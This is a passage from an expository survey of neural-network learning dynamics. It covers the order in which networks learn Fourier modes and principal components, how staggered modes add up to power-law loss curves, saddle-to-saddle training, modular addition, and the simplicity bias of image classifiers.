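As training continues, the bend moves to higher ranks. Its rank grows in proportion to time when q = 1, to the square of time when q = 0.5, and to the square root of time when q = 2. The tail exponent stays the same, but the slope measured over a fixed range of ranks falls. For p = 2 and q = 1, the slope between ranks 100 and 200 is 3.93 when the bend is at rank 10, 3.37 when it is at rank 100, and 2.02 when it is at rank 1,000. A low slope can therefore mean that the tail is flat or that the network has already learned the modes in that range. For this reason,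 Liu and colleagues use higher ranks for larger language models.

### How long the weak modes take

Mode R has reached a share 1 − δ of its target when e^(−κt) has fallen to δ, which happens at

T = ln(1/δ)·R^q / η

All stronger modes learn faster and have already passed this point, so T is also the time the network needs to learn every mode up to rank R. The formula has two unknowns, η and q, and an early measurement of one mode in the head eliminates η.

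Suppose that two runs both have p = 2, and that both have learned the mode at rank 10 to 90% at time t₀. Then ηt₀·10^(−q) equals ln 10 in each run. The mode at rank 1,000 reaches 90% when ηt·1,000^(−q) equals ln 10. Dividing one equation by the other gives

t = t₀·100^q

| | Run with q = 1 | Run with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent p + 2q | 4 | 3 |
| Slope between ranks 100 and 200 at t₀ | 3.84 | 2.72 |
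| Crossover rank at t₀ | 23 | 53 |
| Share of mode 1,000 learned at t₀ | 2.3% | 21% |
| Time at which mode 1,000 reaches 90% | 100 t₀ | 10 t₀ |

The run with the flatter tail reaches the same point ten times sooner. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, among runs that agree on a mode in the head at the same early time, the one with the smallest tail exponent is the first to learn any band of modes that extends beyond that mode. If we measure time in training tokens, that run also needs the least data. In this example, the slopes measured at t₀ are not exactly 4 and 3 because the window is too close to the bend, but they rank the two runs correctly.

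The comparison fails if the heads do not match. If η is 50 times smaller in the run with q = 0.5 than in the other, that run takes 1.6 times as long to learn mode 1,000, despite its flatter tail. The comparison also fails if the runs differ in p. A run with p = 1 and q = 1 has a tail exponent of 3 but is exactly as slow as one with p = 2 and q = 1. The forecast works because, with p and the head fixed, q alone determines both the slope and the delay. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict the forecast to runs of the same architecture.

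They also prove a simpler version that does not need power laws. In this version, all modes have equal targets and are split into a fast group and a slow group, each with a common rate. Among runs with the same fast rate, those in which the fast group holds more of the activation variance at a given early time take longer to reach a given loss, because a head-heavy spectrum early in training means that the slow group has made little progress.

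### Equal loss, different spectra

A comparison of two runs proves that the loss does not determine the spectrum. Each run has m modes, all with target 1 and all starting at zero. The modes have the same rate in run A and different rates in run B. Both losses fall steadily from m/2 towards zero, so each run passes through any given loss in between exactly once. In run A the modes are always equal, so each holds 1/m of the activation variance. In run B the fastest mode is always ahead, so it holds more than 1/m. The spectra therefore differ at every loss between m/2 and zero.

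The difference is already large with two modes. In run A, both modes have rate 1, and in run B, the rates are 4 and 1. When the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.25, both coefficients are 0.5 in run A, while in run B the fast mode's coefficient is 0.79 and the slow mode's is 0.32. The fast mode then accounts for 86% of the activation variance in run B, compared with 50% for each mode in run A.

In this model, two runs can have different spectra at equal loss only if the ratios between their rates differ, which in the power-law version means a different q. A difference in overall speed is not enough. If every rate in one run is twice that in the other, the faster run passes through the same states in half the time, so the spectra match whenever the losses do.

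Liu and colleagues observed such differences when they trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the cyclic task with batches of 32 to 512 examples. At the same validation loss, smaller batches gave visibly steeper tails.

### Why the gradient spectrum is in the opposite order

The activation spectrum measures what the network has learned. The gradient spectrum measures how strongly training is still changing each mode. In the model, the energy of the update along mode r is

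κᵣ²(βᵣ − aᵣ)²

With rates of 4 and 1 and equal targets of 1 again, the update energies start at 16 and 1, so the fast mode dominates. Its update energy then shrinks as e^(−8t), while that of the slow mode shrinks as e^(−2t). The two are equal at time ln(4)/3 = 0.46. By time 1, the slow mode's update energy is 25 times that of the fast mode, although the fast mode is still ahead in the activation spectrum, by 0.96 to 0.40. With more modes, every pair has one such crossing. After the last crossing, the order of the modes in the gradient spectrum is the reverse of their order in the activation spectrum.

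The complete reversal, which Liu and colleagues prove for equal targets, requires a finite number of modes. With the two power laws, the orders are opposite only for modes that the network has largely learned. Setting the derivative of the update energy to zero shows that it peaks where x = 1 + p/(2q), which is at half the crossover rank for p = 2 and q = 1. Far beyond the bend, both spectra fall with the same slope, p + 2q, because the coefficient of a mode that the network has barely started to learn is about its initial update multiplied by the time. The peak of the gradient spectrum therefore moves outwards with the bend, and the last modes become the largest in that spectrum only when the bend has passed its end.

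### How staggered modes add up to a smooth loss curve

The total loss is

L(t) = ½ Σ C·r^(−p)·e^(−2ηt·r^(−q))

Modes well below the crossover rank contribute almost nothing to this sum, and modes well above it still contribute their full energy. The loss is therefore roughly the target energy beyond r*. For p > 1, the sum of r^(−p) from r* onwards is proportional to r*^(−(p−1)). Inserting r* = (ηt)^(1/q) gives

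L(t) ∝ t^(−(p−1)/q)

The loss follows a power law in time even though each mode approaches its target exponentially. Replacing the sum with an integral also gives the power law's constant. For p = 2, the loss is about C/(4ηt) if q = 1 and C/(4η²t²) if q = 0.5, so training ten times longer reduces it by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. With a finite number of modes, the power law ends when the bend reaches the last mode, and the loss then falls exponentially.

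Both of these losses equal C/(4r*), where r* is the crossover rank. Two such runs with the same loss therefore have the same crossover rank and differ only in how sharply the spectrum bends there and how steep the tail is. If that rank is 100, the run with q = 1 has learned mode 10 almost completely and 9.5% of mode 1,000, while the run with q = 0.5 has learned 96% of mode 10 and 27% of mode 1,000. The losses are equal because the second run has learned more of the weak modes and less of the strong ones, and the two differences cancel.

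The same exponent appears in models where each mode is learned abruptly. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies layers made of interchangeable parts, such as hidden units or attention heads, and proves that near zero weights, under mild conditions, all such layers reduce to the same quadratic formula. In the solvable cases, the modes grow along S-shaped curves, and a mode with growth rate ζ switches on after a time of about ln(1/ε)/ζ, where ε is the size of the starting weights. As ε goes to zero, each mode removes its share of the loss in a single drop. If the shares fall as k^(−α₁) and the growth rates as k^(−α₂), the drops add up to a power law with exponent (α₁ − 1)/α₂, which is the formula above in different notation.

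Ziyin and colleagues tested the result on a tanh network with Fourier waves as inputs, scaled so that the required power laws held. The loss followed a power law slightly steeper than predicted, which they attribute to starting weights that were small but not infinitesimal. An ordinary network given the raw input did not show a power law. The gradual arrival of modes is therefore not enough to produce the smooth curve, which also depends on how the strengths and rates are distributed.

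Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, prove a similar result for a network whose hidden units square their inputs. This "student" network learns from examples labelled by a "teacher" of the same kind, in which direction j has the coefficient j^(−α). That coefficient gives the direction an energy of j^(−2α) and a learning time proportional to j^α, so p = 2α and q = α in the notation of the one-layer model. For α above 0.5, the error falls as t^(−(2α−1)/α), as the formula predicts, until it reaches a floor that depends on the number of hidden units in the student. For α below 0.5 (p below 1), most of the energy lies in the many weak directions, and the error is 1 − c·t^((1−2α)/α), for a constant c, until it reaches zero or the student runs out of units.

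Phase retrieval is the task of recovering a hidden vector from only the squares of its inner products with the inputs. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for inputs whose variance along direction i falls as i^(−a), with a > 1. At first the directions are not learned independently. The estimate starts with almost no overlap with the hidden vector, and a substantial overlap develops in a time proportional to the logarithm of the dimension. The overlap then slowly approaches its final value. Late in training, each coordinate converges exponentially at a rate proportional to the input variance along it, as in the one-layer model.

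In that late phase both exponents equal a, because the variance sets both the rate of a coordinate and its weight in the loss. The formula then gives an exponent of (a − 1)/a, so the loss should reach ε after a time of about ε^(−a/(a−1)). Braun and colleagues prove a weaker upper bound, showing that the overlap comes within ε of its final value after a time of at most order ε^(−2a/(a−1))·ln(1/ε). Their bound is compatible with this estimate but also allows slower convergence.

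| Model | p | q | Exponent of the loss curve | How a single mode arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift, Liu and colleagues | p | q | (p − 1)/q | gradually |
| Quadratic forms, Ziyin and colleagues | α₁ | α₂ | (α₁ − 1)/α₂ | abruptly |
| Quadratic network, Ben Arous and colleagues | 2α | α | (2α − 1)/α | abruptly |
| Phase retrieval, late phase, Braun and colleagues | a | a | (a − 1)/a, from the formula | gradually |

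A smooth power-law loss is therefore not evidence that the network learns its modes gradually. The activation spectrum is more informative, because its tail has slope p + 2q only when modes learn at fixed rates. When modes instead grow in proportion to their size, those far beyond the bend are still close to their starting values, so their spectrum reflects the initialisation. Modes grow this way in the two-layer Fourier model of Liu and colleagues.

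Phase retrieval also shows that the loss can be small before the network has learned the tail. With a = 2 and 10,000 directions, the first 100 directions hold 99.4% of the input variance. A network that has learned only these has a small loss but still has 99% of the coordinates wrong. Braun and colleagues therefore also track the average squared error of the coordinates, which barely falls until the overlap has nearly converged.

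### What sets the rates

The model's validity depends on q. Liu and colleagues connect the theory to their batch experiments by letting η and q depend on the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. They assume this dependence without deriving it. Gradient flow uses the exact gradient at every moment, so the equations contain no batches. Where q has been derived, as for the circle, it comes from the kernel, and so from the architecture and the input distribution.

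There is also reason to doubt that batch size alone could change q here. In a linear model with squared error, the gradient is linear in the weights and its average over random batches is the full gradient. So at a given learning rate, plain gradient descent moves each coefficient along the same average path for every batch size. A smaller batch gives more steps for the same number of tokens, which changes η, and makes the steps noisier. The noise can add variance to the weak modes, which changes the measured tail but not how fast the network learns them. For q itself to differ, something outside the model has to change the rates, such as an optimiser that rescales its updates or a kernel that changes during training.

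In the small Transformer, the spectrum at a given loss varies with batch size, but this doesn't show that the rates cause the variation. Because the Fourier modes of the cyclic task are known in advance, an experimenter could track each coefficient at several batch sizes and fit its rate directly.

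## Two-layer networks that pick up Fourier features one at a time

In the one-layer model, the theorist has to choose a learning rate for every wave. Liu and colleagues also study a two-layer version, in which each wave's target and the current size of its weights determine how fast the network learns it.

### A pair of weights for every wave

The output of the two-layer Fourier factor model is a sum of waves φᵣ, and the coefficient of each wave is the product of two trainable weights:

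f = Σ uᵣvᵣφᵣ

The loss is ½Σ(uᵣvᵣ − βᵣ)², where βᵣ is the target coefficient. The waves are orthogonal, so they don't affect one another. If uᵣ and vᵣ start equal and positive, the learned coefficient mᵣ = uᵣvᵣ follows the logistic equation of the two-layer linear network:

dmᵣ/dt = 2mᵣ(βᵣ − mᵣ)

If all the network's coefficients start at the same small value, it learns a high-frequency wave with a large target coefficient before a low-frequency wave with a small one. In contrast, the networks Rahaman and colleagues trained learned low-frequency waves first, even when those had the smallest amplitudes.

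Take two waves with targets 1 and 0.1 that both start at 0.001.

| Time | Share of the strong wave learned | Share of the weak wave learned | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 3% | 99.07% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 7% | 99.14% |
| 23 | 100% | 50% | 99.75% |
| 34 | 100% | 90% | 99.99% |

At time 10, the loss has fallen by 99%, but the weak wave is at only 7% of its target. Between times 6 and 10, the loss barely moves, although the weak coefficient more than doubles. Someone who stopped training on that plateau would miss almost all of the weak feature. If the two waves approached their targets at fixed rates of 2 and 0.2, the final rates of the logistic curves, the weak wave would be at 86% of its target by time 10.

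The model's waves exist from the start, each with its own pair of weights, so training only adjusts their sizes. This is a limitation because an ordinary network must also form the waves.

### Task-band concentration

Liu and colleagues measure feature learning in this model with a score called task-band concentration. Let S be the set of waves that the task uses, meaning those with a positive target. The score is their share of all the learned coefficients:

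H_S = Σ_{r in S} mᵣ / Σ_{all r} mᵣ

If uᵣφᵣ is the activity of hidden unit r, its variance is uᵣ² = mᵣ, so the score is also the share of the hidden layer's variance in the task band.

To prove that the score always rises, note that every wave in the band starts below its target, so its coefficient grows under the logistic equation. A wave outside the band has a target of zero, so its equation becomes dm/dt = −2m² and its coefficient shrinks as m₀/(1 + 2m₀t), where m₀ is the starting value. The score therefore rises, because its numerator grows while the rest of its denominator shrinks. The proof requires S to include every wave with a positive target. If S held only the weak wave of the example, the score would fall while the strong wave grew.

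Like the loss, the score mainly follows the strong waves, so it can be high before the network has learned the whole band. If we add 98 unused waves to the example, each starting at 0.001, the score begins at 2%. It reaches 84% when the strong wave is at half its target, and is 91% at time 10, when the weak wave is still at 7%. By the time the weak wave reaches 90%, the score has risen only to 92%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the unused waves, which take 500 units of time to halve.

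To see whether something similar happens in a real network, Liu and colleagues used their small Transformer for the cyclic task. It had two layers and four attention heads, and was trained on 32,000 sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. They trained four versions, each adding one change to the version before: a baseline, one with rotary position encoding (which represents positions as rotations), one with the optimiser Muon, and one with an output matrix separate from the input embedding. They took the Fourier transform of the hidden states and measured the share of energy in the task band.

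Before training, the energy was spread over many waves. At the end, the last version had sharp spikes at a few of them. Separating the output matrix raised the height of the peak, a related measure, about five times as much as either of the earlier changes did. The last version was also the most concentrated in all eight bands tried in a variant of the analysis.

The experiment is good evidence that training concentrates the hidden activity on a few waves. It doesn't test the logistic equation, because fixed rates would produce the same rise, with waves in the band approaching their targets and the others decaying to zero. Varying the size of the starting weights could distinguish the two mechanisms. Liu and colleagues present the Transformer as qualitative support and restrict their theorems to the simpler models.

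### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of how neurons come to represent particular features. For a two-layer network that starts from very small weights, it replaces gradient flow with an algorithm that alternates between two steps.

Neuron i has input weights wᵢ and output weights aᵢ, and contributes fᵢ(x) = aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) to the output, where σ is an activation function with σ(0) = 0. Write θᵢ for all of its weights together and ‖θᵢ‖ for their overall size. A neuron is dormant while ‖θᵢ‖ is close to zero, so that it contributes almost nothing, and active once it affects the output. The residual r(x) is the target minus the combined output of the active neurons. The utility of a dormant neuron is the average product of its contribution and the residual:

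Uᵢ(θ) = average over x of fᵢ(x; θ)·r(x)

A neuron with high utility would reduce the loss if it grew. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. All neurons start dormant, so the residual is the target itself.
2. Each dormant neuron turns in the direction that raises its utility. The dormant neurons don't affect one another, because none of them changes the residual.
3. The first neuron whose size reaches 1 becomes active.
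4. All active neurons adjust their weights together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new residual, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until no dormant neurons remain or the loss is at a local minimum.

The loss stays flat during the turning and drops during the re-fitting. Neurons that have not yet activated keep the size and direction they have reached, so they enter the next cycle with a head start.

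The separation into steps works because a small neuron turns much faster than it grows. Let κ be the number of small weights that multiply together in the utility, which is 2 for a linear neuron and 3 for a neuron that squares its input. A dormant neuron then grows according to

d‖θᵢ‖/dt = ηκ‖θᵢ‖^(κ−1)·Uᵢ(θᵢ/‖θᵢ‖)

where η is the learning rate. Its direction changes at a rate proportional to ‖θᵢ‖^(κ−2), which is larger by a factor of 1/‖θᵢ‖. Integrating the growth equation gives the time at which the neuron activates. Let Sᵢ(t) be the accumulated utility, the integral of κUᵢ from 0 to t along the neuron's changing direction. The neuron jumps when ηSᵢ(t) reaches

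- ln(1/‖θᵢ(0)‖) if κ = 2
- (‖θᵢ(0)‖^(−(κ−2)) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ is larger than 2.

For a starting size of 0.01, these thresholds are 4.6 for κ = 2 and 99 for κ = 3. The delay depends on the logarithm of the starting size when κ = 2 and on a power of it when κ = 3. The same change occurs when a linear network goes from two layers to three.

The Fourier factor model provides a check on this rule. Each wave's maximum utility is β/2, so with η = 1 the rule predicts a jump at time ln(1/‖θ(0)‖)/β. In the example with targets 1 and 0.1, the predicted times are 3.1 and 31, while the exact halfway times are 3.45 and 23. The estimate for the weak wave is poor because a wave with target 0.1 never reaches size 1. The threshold matters less when the starting weights are smaller. If both coefficients start at 10⁻¹², the rule predicts 13.5 and 135, and the exact times are 13.8 and 127.

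Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, the algorithm matches gradient flow in the limit of vanishing starting weights. In these networks, as in the factor model, every input coordinate has its own pair of weights. The proof also covers correlated inputs. In that case, a coefficient that was useful earlier can return to zero and become dormant again when the network re-fits.

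For other networks they have partial results.

| Network | What each cycle adds | How the wait depends on strength | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | one coefficient | inversely | proved in the limit |
| Fully connected linear | one rank | inversely | conjecture, matches simulations |
| Linear attention | one principal component of the inputs | at least as 1/λ² | lower bound, matches simulations |
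| Squaring neurons, modular addition | one Fourier frequency | at least as 1/strength³ | steps partly proved, timing matches simulations |

The fully connected linear network shows why re-fitting is a separate step. When the inputs are not whitened, the network initially grows fastest along the strongest singular direction of the input–output correlation. The best rank-one solution also depends on the input covariance, so it can lie along a somewhat different direction. The network therefore starts growing along the singular direction and then settles on the direction of the best rank-one solution. In simulations by Kunin and colleagues, the predicted sequence matched training well whether or not the two directions agreed.

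The linear attention model learns to do regression from examples in its input. It receives pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule and has to predict y for a new x. A dormant attention head turns towards the strongest principal component that no active head has captured. If λ is the variance along that component, the highest utility is proportional to λ², so for a given starting size, halving the variance makes the head take at least four times as long to become active.

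### Modular addition with unequal frequencies

Modular addition is addition on a clock face: with 20 positions, 15 + 8 gives 3. Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a template, a list x of p values, shifted around the cycle. The number 0 is the template itself and the number a is the template shifted by a positions. The network receives the shifted templates for a and b and has to produce the one for a + b. Each hidden neuron computes

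(u·xₐ + v·x_b)² w

where xₐ and x_b are the two shifted templates, u and v are the neuron's input weights and w its output weights.

Squaring is useful because it produces a wave in a + b. If u and v are waves of the same frequency, the two dot products are cosines of angles A and B that grow with a and b respectively. The square of their sum contains 2·cos A·cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The cos(A + B) term is the useful wave, and the other terms cancel when several neurons use the same frequency with different phases.

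Kunin and colleagues prove that in the neuron with the highest utility, all three weight vectors are waves at the template's strongest frequency, the one with the largest Fourier coefficient. The neuron's utility is proportional to the cube of that coefficient's size. They also prove that six or more neurons tuned to one frequency can fit it completely, and that this removes the frequency from the residual without changing the others. The next cycle therefore starts with the same problem minus the strongest frequency.

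In their experiment, p was 20 and the template was a sum of three cosine waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network had 18 hidden neurons, enough for six per frequency. It learned the frequencies in order of strength. At the end, each neuron had a single dominant frequency, and neurons with the same dominant frequency had different phases. Run numerically from the same starting weights, the algorithm closely matched the rise of each frequency under gradient descent.

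Their formula gives the loss at each plateau. Each unlearned frequency contributes its squared strength divided by p, so the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. After the network learns two of the three frequencies, the loss has dropped by 95%, but the output still lacks frequency 5. The delay is longer than in the factor model because the utility depends on the cube of the strength. From a given starting size, a frequency half as strong needs at least eight times as long to grow, compared with about twice as long under the logistic equation.

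The argument is not a complete proof for the whole of training. It assumes that all the neurons for one frequency activate together, but the algorithm activates them one at a time. The waiting times are lower bounds, which Kunin and colleagues derive by assuming that each neuron turns instantly. They show that the turning time becomes negligible compared with the wait only when κ = 2, but here κ = 3.

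The theorem also appears too strong in claiming that the utility has no local maxima besides those at the strongest frequency, which would mean that almost every dormant neuron turns to that frequency. Mixing a small amount ε of the strongest frequency into a neuron tuned to a weaker one adds utility of order ε³, because all three weight vectors must change, but weakening the existing wave loses utility of order ε². The utility therefore falls, so the weaker frequency is also a local maximum, and neurons can settle on different frequencies from the start. The strongest frequency still tends to be learned first, because neurons tuned to it accumulate utility faster.

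### When the encoding favours no frequency

Most work on modular addition uses one-hot inputs, in which the number a is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 at position a. Such a list contains every frequency at equal strength, so the rule that stronger modes are learned first predicts that all frequencies will be learned at the same time.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this case with p = 23, training a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and its output wave had twice the phase of its input wave. All 11 possible frequencies appeared across the network, and the starting weights determined which one each neuron learned.

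A neuron with random weights contains a little of every frequency. For each one, let A be the amplitude in its input weights, B the amplitude in its output weights, and D the misalignment, meaning the gap between twice the input phase and the output phase. While the network's output is small, squaring neurons follow

dA/dt ≈ 2p·A·B·cos D

dB/dt ≈ p·A²·cos D

A third equation describes how the phases move towards alignment. The frequencies inside a neuron don't interact at this stage, so each grows at a speed set by its own amplitudes and misalignment. A frequency with large amplitudes and a small D grows fastest. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

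Small initial differences are enough because growth is faster than exponential. Suppose that two frequencies are perfectly aligned and that A² = 2B² for both. The equations reduce to dB/dt = 2pB², with the solution

B(t) = 1/(1/B₀ − 2pt)

If one frequency starts at B₀ = 0.0011 and the other at 0.0010, the smaller one is only at 0.01 when the larger one reaches 0.1, so a 10% lead has grown to a factor of ten. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

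He and colleagues prove part of this. For squaring neurons whose frequencies all start with the same small amplitude, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability, within a time of order log p divided by the product of p and the starting amplitude. The evidence for the role of amplitude comes from the equations and from simulations that varied both amplitude and misalignment. Their main experiments used ReLU neurons because squaring neurons often trained unstably, with a few well-aligned neurons outgrowing the rest. The two cases are close, though, since a trained ReLU network still answered every question correctly after they replaced its ReLUs with squares.

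When all frequencies are equally strong, the network has no weak ones to learn late, and every frequency helps. He et al. constructed networks of 128 neurons that used only some of the frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and nearly zero with all 11. Each frequency gives a wave that peaks at the right answer but is also high near other answers, and adding frequencies sharpens the peak.

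The two studies describe opposite extremes of the same competition between frequencies. In the experiment of Kunin and colleagues, a frequency grows at a rate proportional to the cube of its strength times the square of its current size. Other things being equal, a frequency half as strong as another could therefore win inside a neuron only if it started about eight times larger. If the strengths differ by 10%, the weaker frequency needs to start only a third larger. The order in which frequencies are learned is reliable when their strengths are far apart, but depends more on chance as the strengths get closer.

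### Which architectures add one unit at a time

The plateaus in these examples all occur near saddles of the loss. A network whose weights start near zero moves from one saddle to the next until it fits the data, a process called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang and colleagues explain why this path can lead from simple solutions to complex ones in many architectures.

Their argument starts from the fact that a wide network contains narrower ones. When zero weights give zero output, a unit whose weights are all zero has zero gradient, so its weights stay at zero. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. Under gradient flow, a network in either state keeps behaving like one with fewer units. The narrow network's best solution is also a point where the wide network has zero gradient, and under mild conditions it is a saddle. These results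 are proved for networks of any depth, and a "unit" can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

Training follows this sequence only if the network stays close to a narrow state as it leaves each saddle. Zhang and colleagues find two ways this happens in two-layer networks.

| Architecture | What a stage adds | What keeps the stages apart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, fully connected or convolutional | one direction, spread over all units | unequal mode strengths |
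| Squaring neurons | one neuron | unequal starting weights |
| Linear self-attention | one attention head | unequal starting weights |
| ReLU networks | one group of neurons with proportional weights | not derived, seen in simulations |

Only the networks in the second and third rows literally add one unit at a time, because their units grow faster than exponentially. This growth also decides the competition between frequencies. For quadratic units with a single output, Zhang and colleagues show that if the weights start at a typical size ε, one unit reaches order 1 while the others are still of order ε. In a linear network, all units grow along the strongest direction at the same exponential rate, so differences in growth separate the directions but not the units.

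Simulations confirmed predictions based on this distinction. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus, because the largest random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them, whereas adding neurons to a linear network makes little difference. Making the mode strengths equal also shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention but did not remove them, whereas it leaves a linear network with only its first plateau. An experimenter could make the same two changes to an unfamiliar network to find out what causes its plateaus.

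Modular addition with squaring neurons has features of both cases. The strengths of the template's frequencies favour learning them in a particular order, and the starting weights affect which neurons take part and when. In Kunin and colleagues' experiment, a stage also involves more than one neuron, because representing a frequency cleanly takes a group of neurons with different phases.

Several kinds of network don't learn in stages this way. In a tanh network, neurons with proportional weights don't act as a single neuron, so nothing holds the network near a narrow state after the first phase. Replacing tanh(z) with z·tanh(z), which is nearly quadratic around zero, restored the stages in simulation. Networks with large random starting weights also start far from any narrow state. If one unit can fit the task, as in a linear network with a single output, later stages have nothing to add.

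The claims about dynamics are less well supported than the claims about geometry. The growth results of Zhang and colleagues concern simplified equations that hold near a saddle. They extend these results to a complete sequence of saddles with a heuristic argument backed by simulations. For deep networks, they conjecture that each layer follows the row of the table that matches its units. Some of the deep networks they simulated learned in stages, but the theory does not yet predict which layer will add the next unit.

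## Image networks and the principal components of their data

Researchers can write down the modes of a linear network or of modular addition in advance, but not those of an image classifier. They can, however, compute the principal components of the images before training and check whether the network learns along the strong ones first.

### Faster convergence along strong components

Networks with different architectures tend to learn the same images early and the same images late. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, trace part of this shared order to the principal components of the images. Their theorem concerns linear networks with very wide hidden layers and random starting weights whose variance is about one over the width. Early in training, each step multiplies the distance between the network's weights along component j and their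 best values by

1 − μ·L·dⱼ

where μ is the learning rate, L the number of layers and dⱼ the eigenvalue of the component. Suppose that this factor is 0.9 for a strong component and 0.999 for one with a hundredth of the variance. After 50 steps, the network has covered 99.5% of the distance along the strong component and 5% along the weak one.

These are the fixed rates of a one-layer model. In such a wide network with L layers, every rate is L times as large, so the modes are learned in the same order. Unlike in a two-layer network with small starting weights, the labels don't affect the rates.

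Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten five-layer linear networks on photographs of cats and dogs. The weights converged first along the strong principal components of the images, and the ten networks also came to agree with one another along those components first. Whitening the images removed the strong components' advantage.

A nonlinear network has no single weight for each principal component, so the researchers changed the test images. They trained 100 small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, on photographs of small mammals. During training, they tested the networks on images rebuilt from only the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell. With 100 it kept rising for longer, and with 1,000 it rose for longer still. The networks probably came to depend on finer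 detail that the reduced images lack, so the fall doesn't mean that they forgot the strong components.

The components also help to predict when networks learn a particular image. For each picture of a cat or dog, Hacohen and Weinshall counted how many leading components a linear classifier needs to classify it correctly. They compared this number with the picture's share of correct classifications across convolutional networks and training epochs. The correlation was −0.93, so the networks learned pictures earlier when the linear classifier needed fewer components. The plot of this result smooths the scores with a moving average, and the correlation for single pictures may be lower.

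Whitening the data tests how much of the learning order the principal components explain. In linear networks, whitening largely eliminated the consistency in learning order between separate groups of networks. In VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, the effect on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) was much weaker overall, but consistency fell by about half among the fifth of the images learned fastest. The principal components therefore matter most early in training, and something else keeps the order consistent later.

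The bias also explains why linear networks take longer to fit shuffled labels than true ones. True labels tend to correlate with the strong components, whereas fitting random labels requires the weak ones. After whitening, the networks fitted both kinds of labels at the same speed. But the experiment by Balestriero and LeCun showed that the components networks learn early need not be the most useful ones.

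### Means, covariances and everything else

Principal components describe only the covariance of the pixels. Edges and shapes also depend on higher-order statistics, which involve averages of products of three or more pixel values. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposes that classifiers first use the average image of each class, then the covariances, and only later the higher-order statistics.

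They derived this sequence for a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first turn towards the difference between the class means, then towards the linear discriminant, which is this difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within the classes. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two pixels, which are uncorrelated within each class and have variances of 4 and 1. The difference of means gives both pixels equal weight and separates the classes by 0.89 standard deviations. The linear discriminant gives the noisier pixel a quarter of the other's weight and separates the classes by 1.12. A further correction comes from fourth-order statistics. The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line throughout, so the neuron uses increasingly complex statistics without computing a more complex kind of function.

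To study deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built imitations of CIFAR-10. The simplest drew each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real class, but none of its higher-order structure. Two more realistic versions came from image generators. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on each version, from the same starting weights, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images.

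| Training images | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, correct means and covariances | about 50 |
| Generative adversarial networks, one for each class | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion model | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, the network gained nothing from the higher-order structure of real images. Random starting weights might favour simple statistics, because a sum of many randomly weighted pixels is nearly Gaussian. To test this, the experimenters repeated the comparison with a ResNet18 that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This network started with large, strongly correlated weights and learned much faster, but it still learned simple statistics before higher-order structure.

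Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. This shows more directly what an ordinary network uses. One kind of test image was drawn from a maximum-entropy distribution, which matches the means and covariances of the image's class but is otherwise as random as possible. Without limits on the pixel values, this distribution is a Gaussian. People can't recognise the CIFAR-10 classes in such images.

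Accuracy peaked early on images that matched only the means, and the peak was lower than on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, some networks temporarily classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real ones. Later in training, accuracy on the artificial images fell, often below chance. The fall was small for handwritten digits, where means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable examples.

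Belrose and colleagues also gave the images of one class the means and covariances of another, while changing each image as little as possible. For a single pixel, the edit is

new value = (old value − mean of class A) · (spread of B / spread of A) + mean of class B

where spread is the standard deviation. The full version does the same with covariance matrices. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class that had supplied the statistics. Chance is 10%. The edited images still contained the shapes of their original class, so means and covariances partly determined the network's answers at that stage.

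There is good evidence that networks learn means before covariances, and covariances before higher-order statistics. It doesn't show that they learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. No distribution has nonzero third-order cumulants (the part of a statistic that lower orders don't explain) and zeros at every higher order, so the imitations of CIFAR-10 can't add one order at a time. Belrose and colleagues tried to generate images with matching third-order statistics but couldn't also match the covariances.

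### Strong components that do not separate the classes

Covariance can affect learning even when it is the same in every class. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) studied this by splitting images into Fourier waves. Each wave has an amplitude and a phase that sets the position of its crests. If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariance, and the higher-order structure depends on the phases. An image that combines the phases of a bird image with the amplitudes of a snake image looks like a noisy bird.

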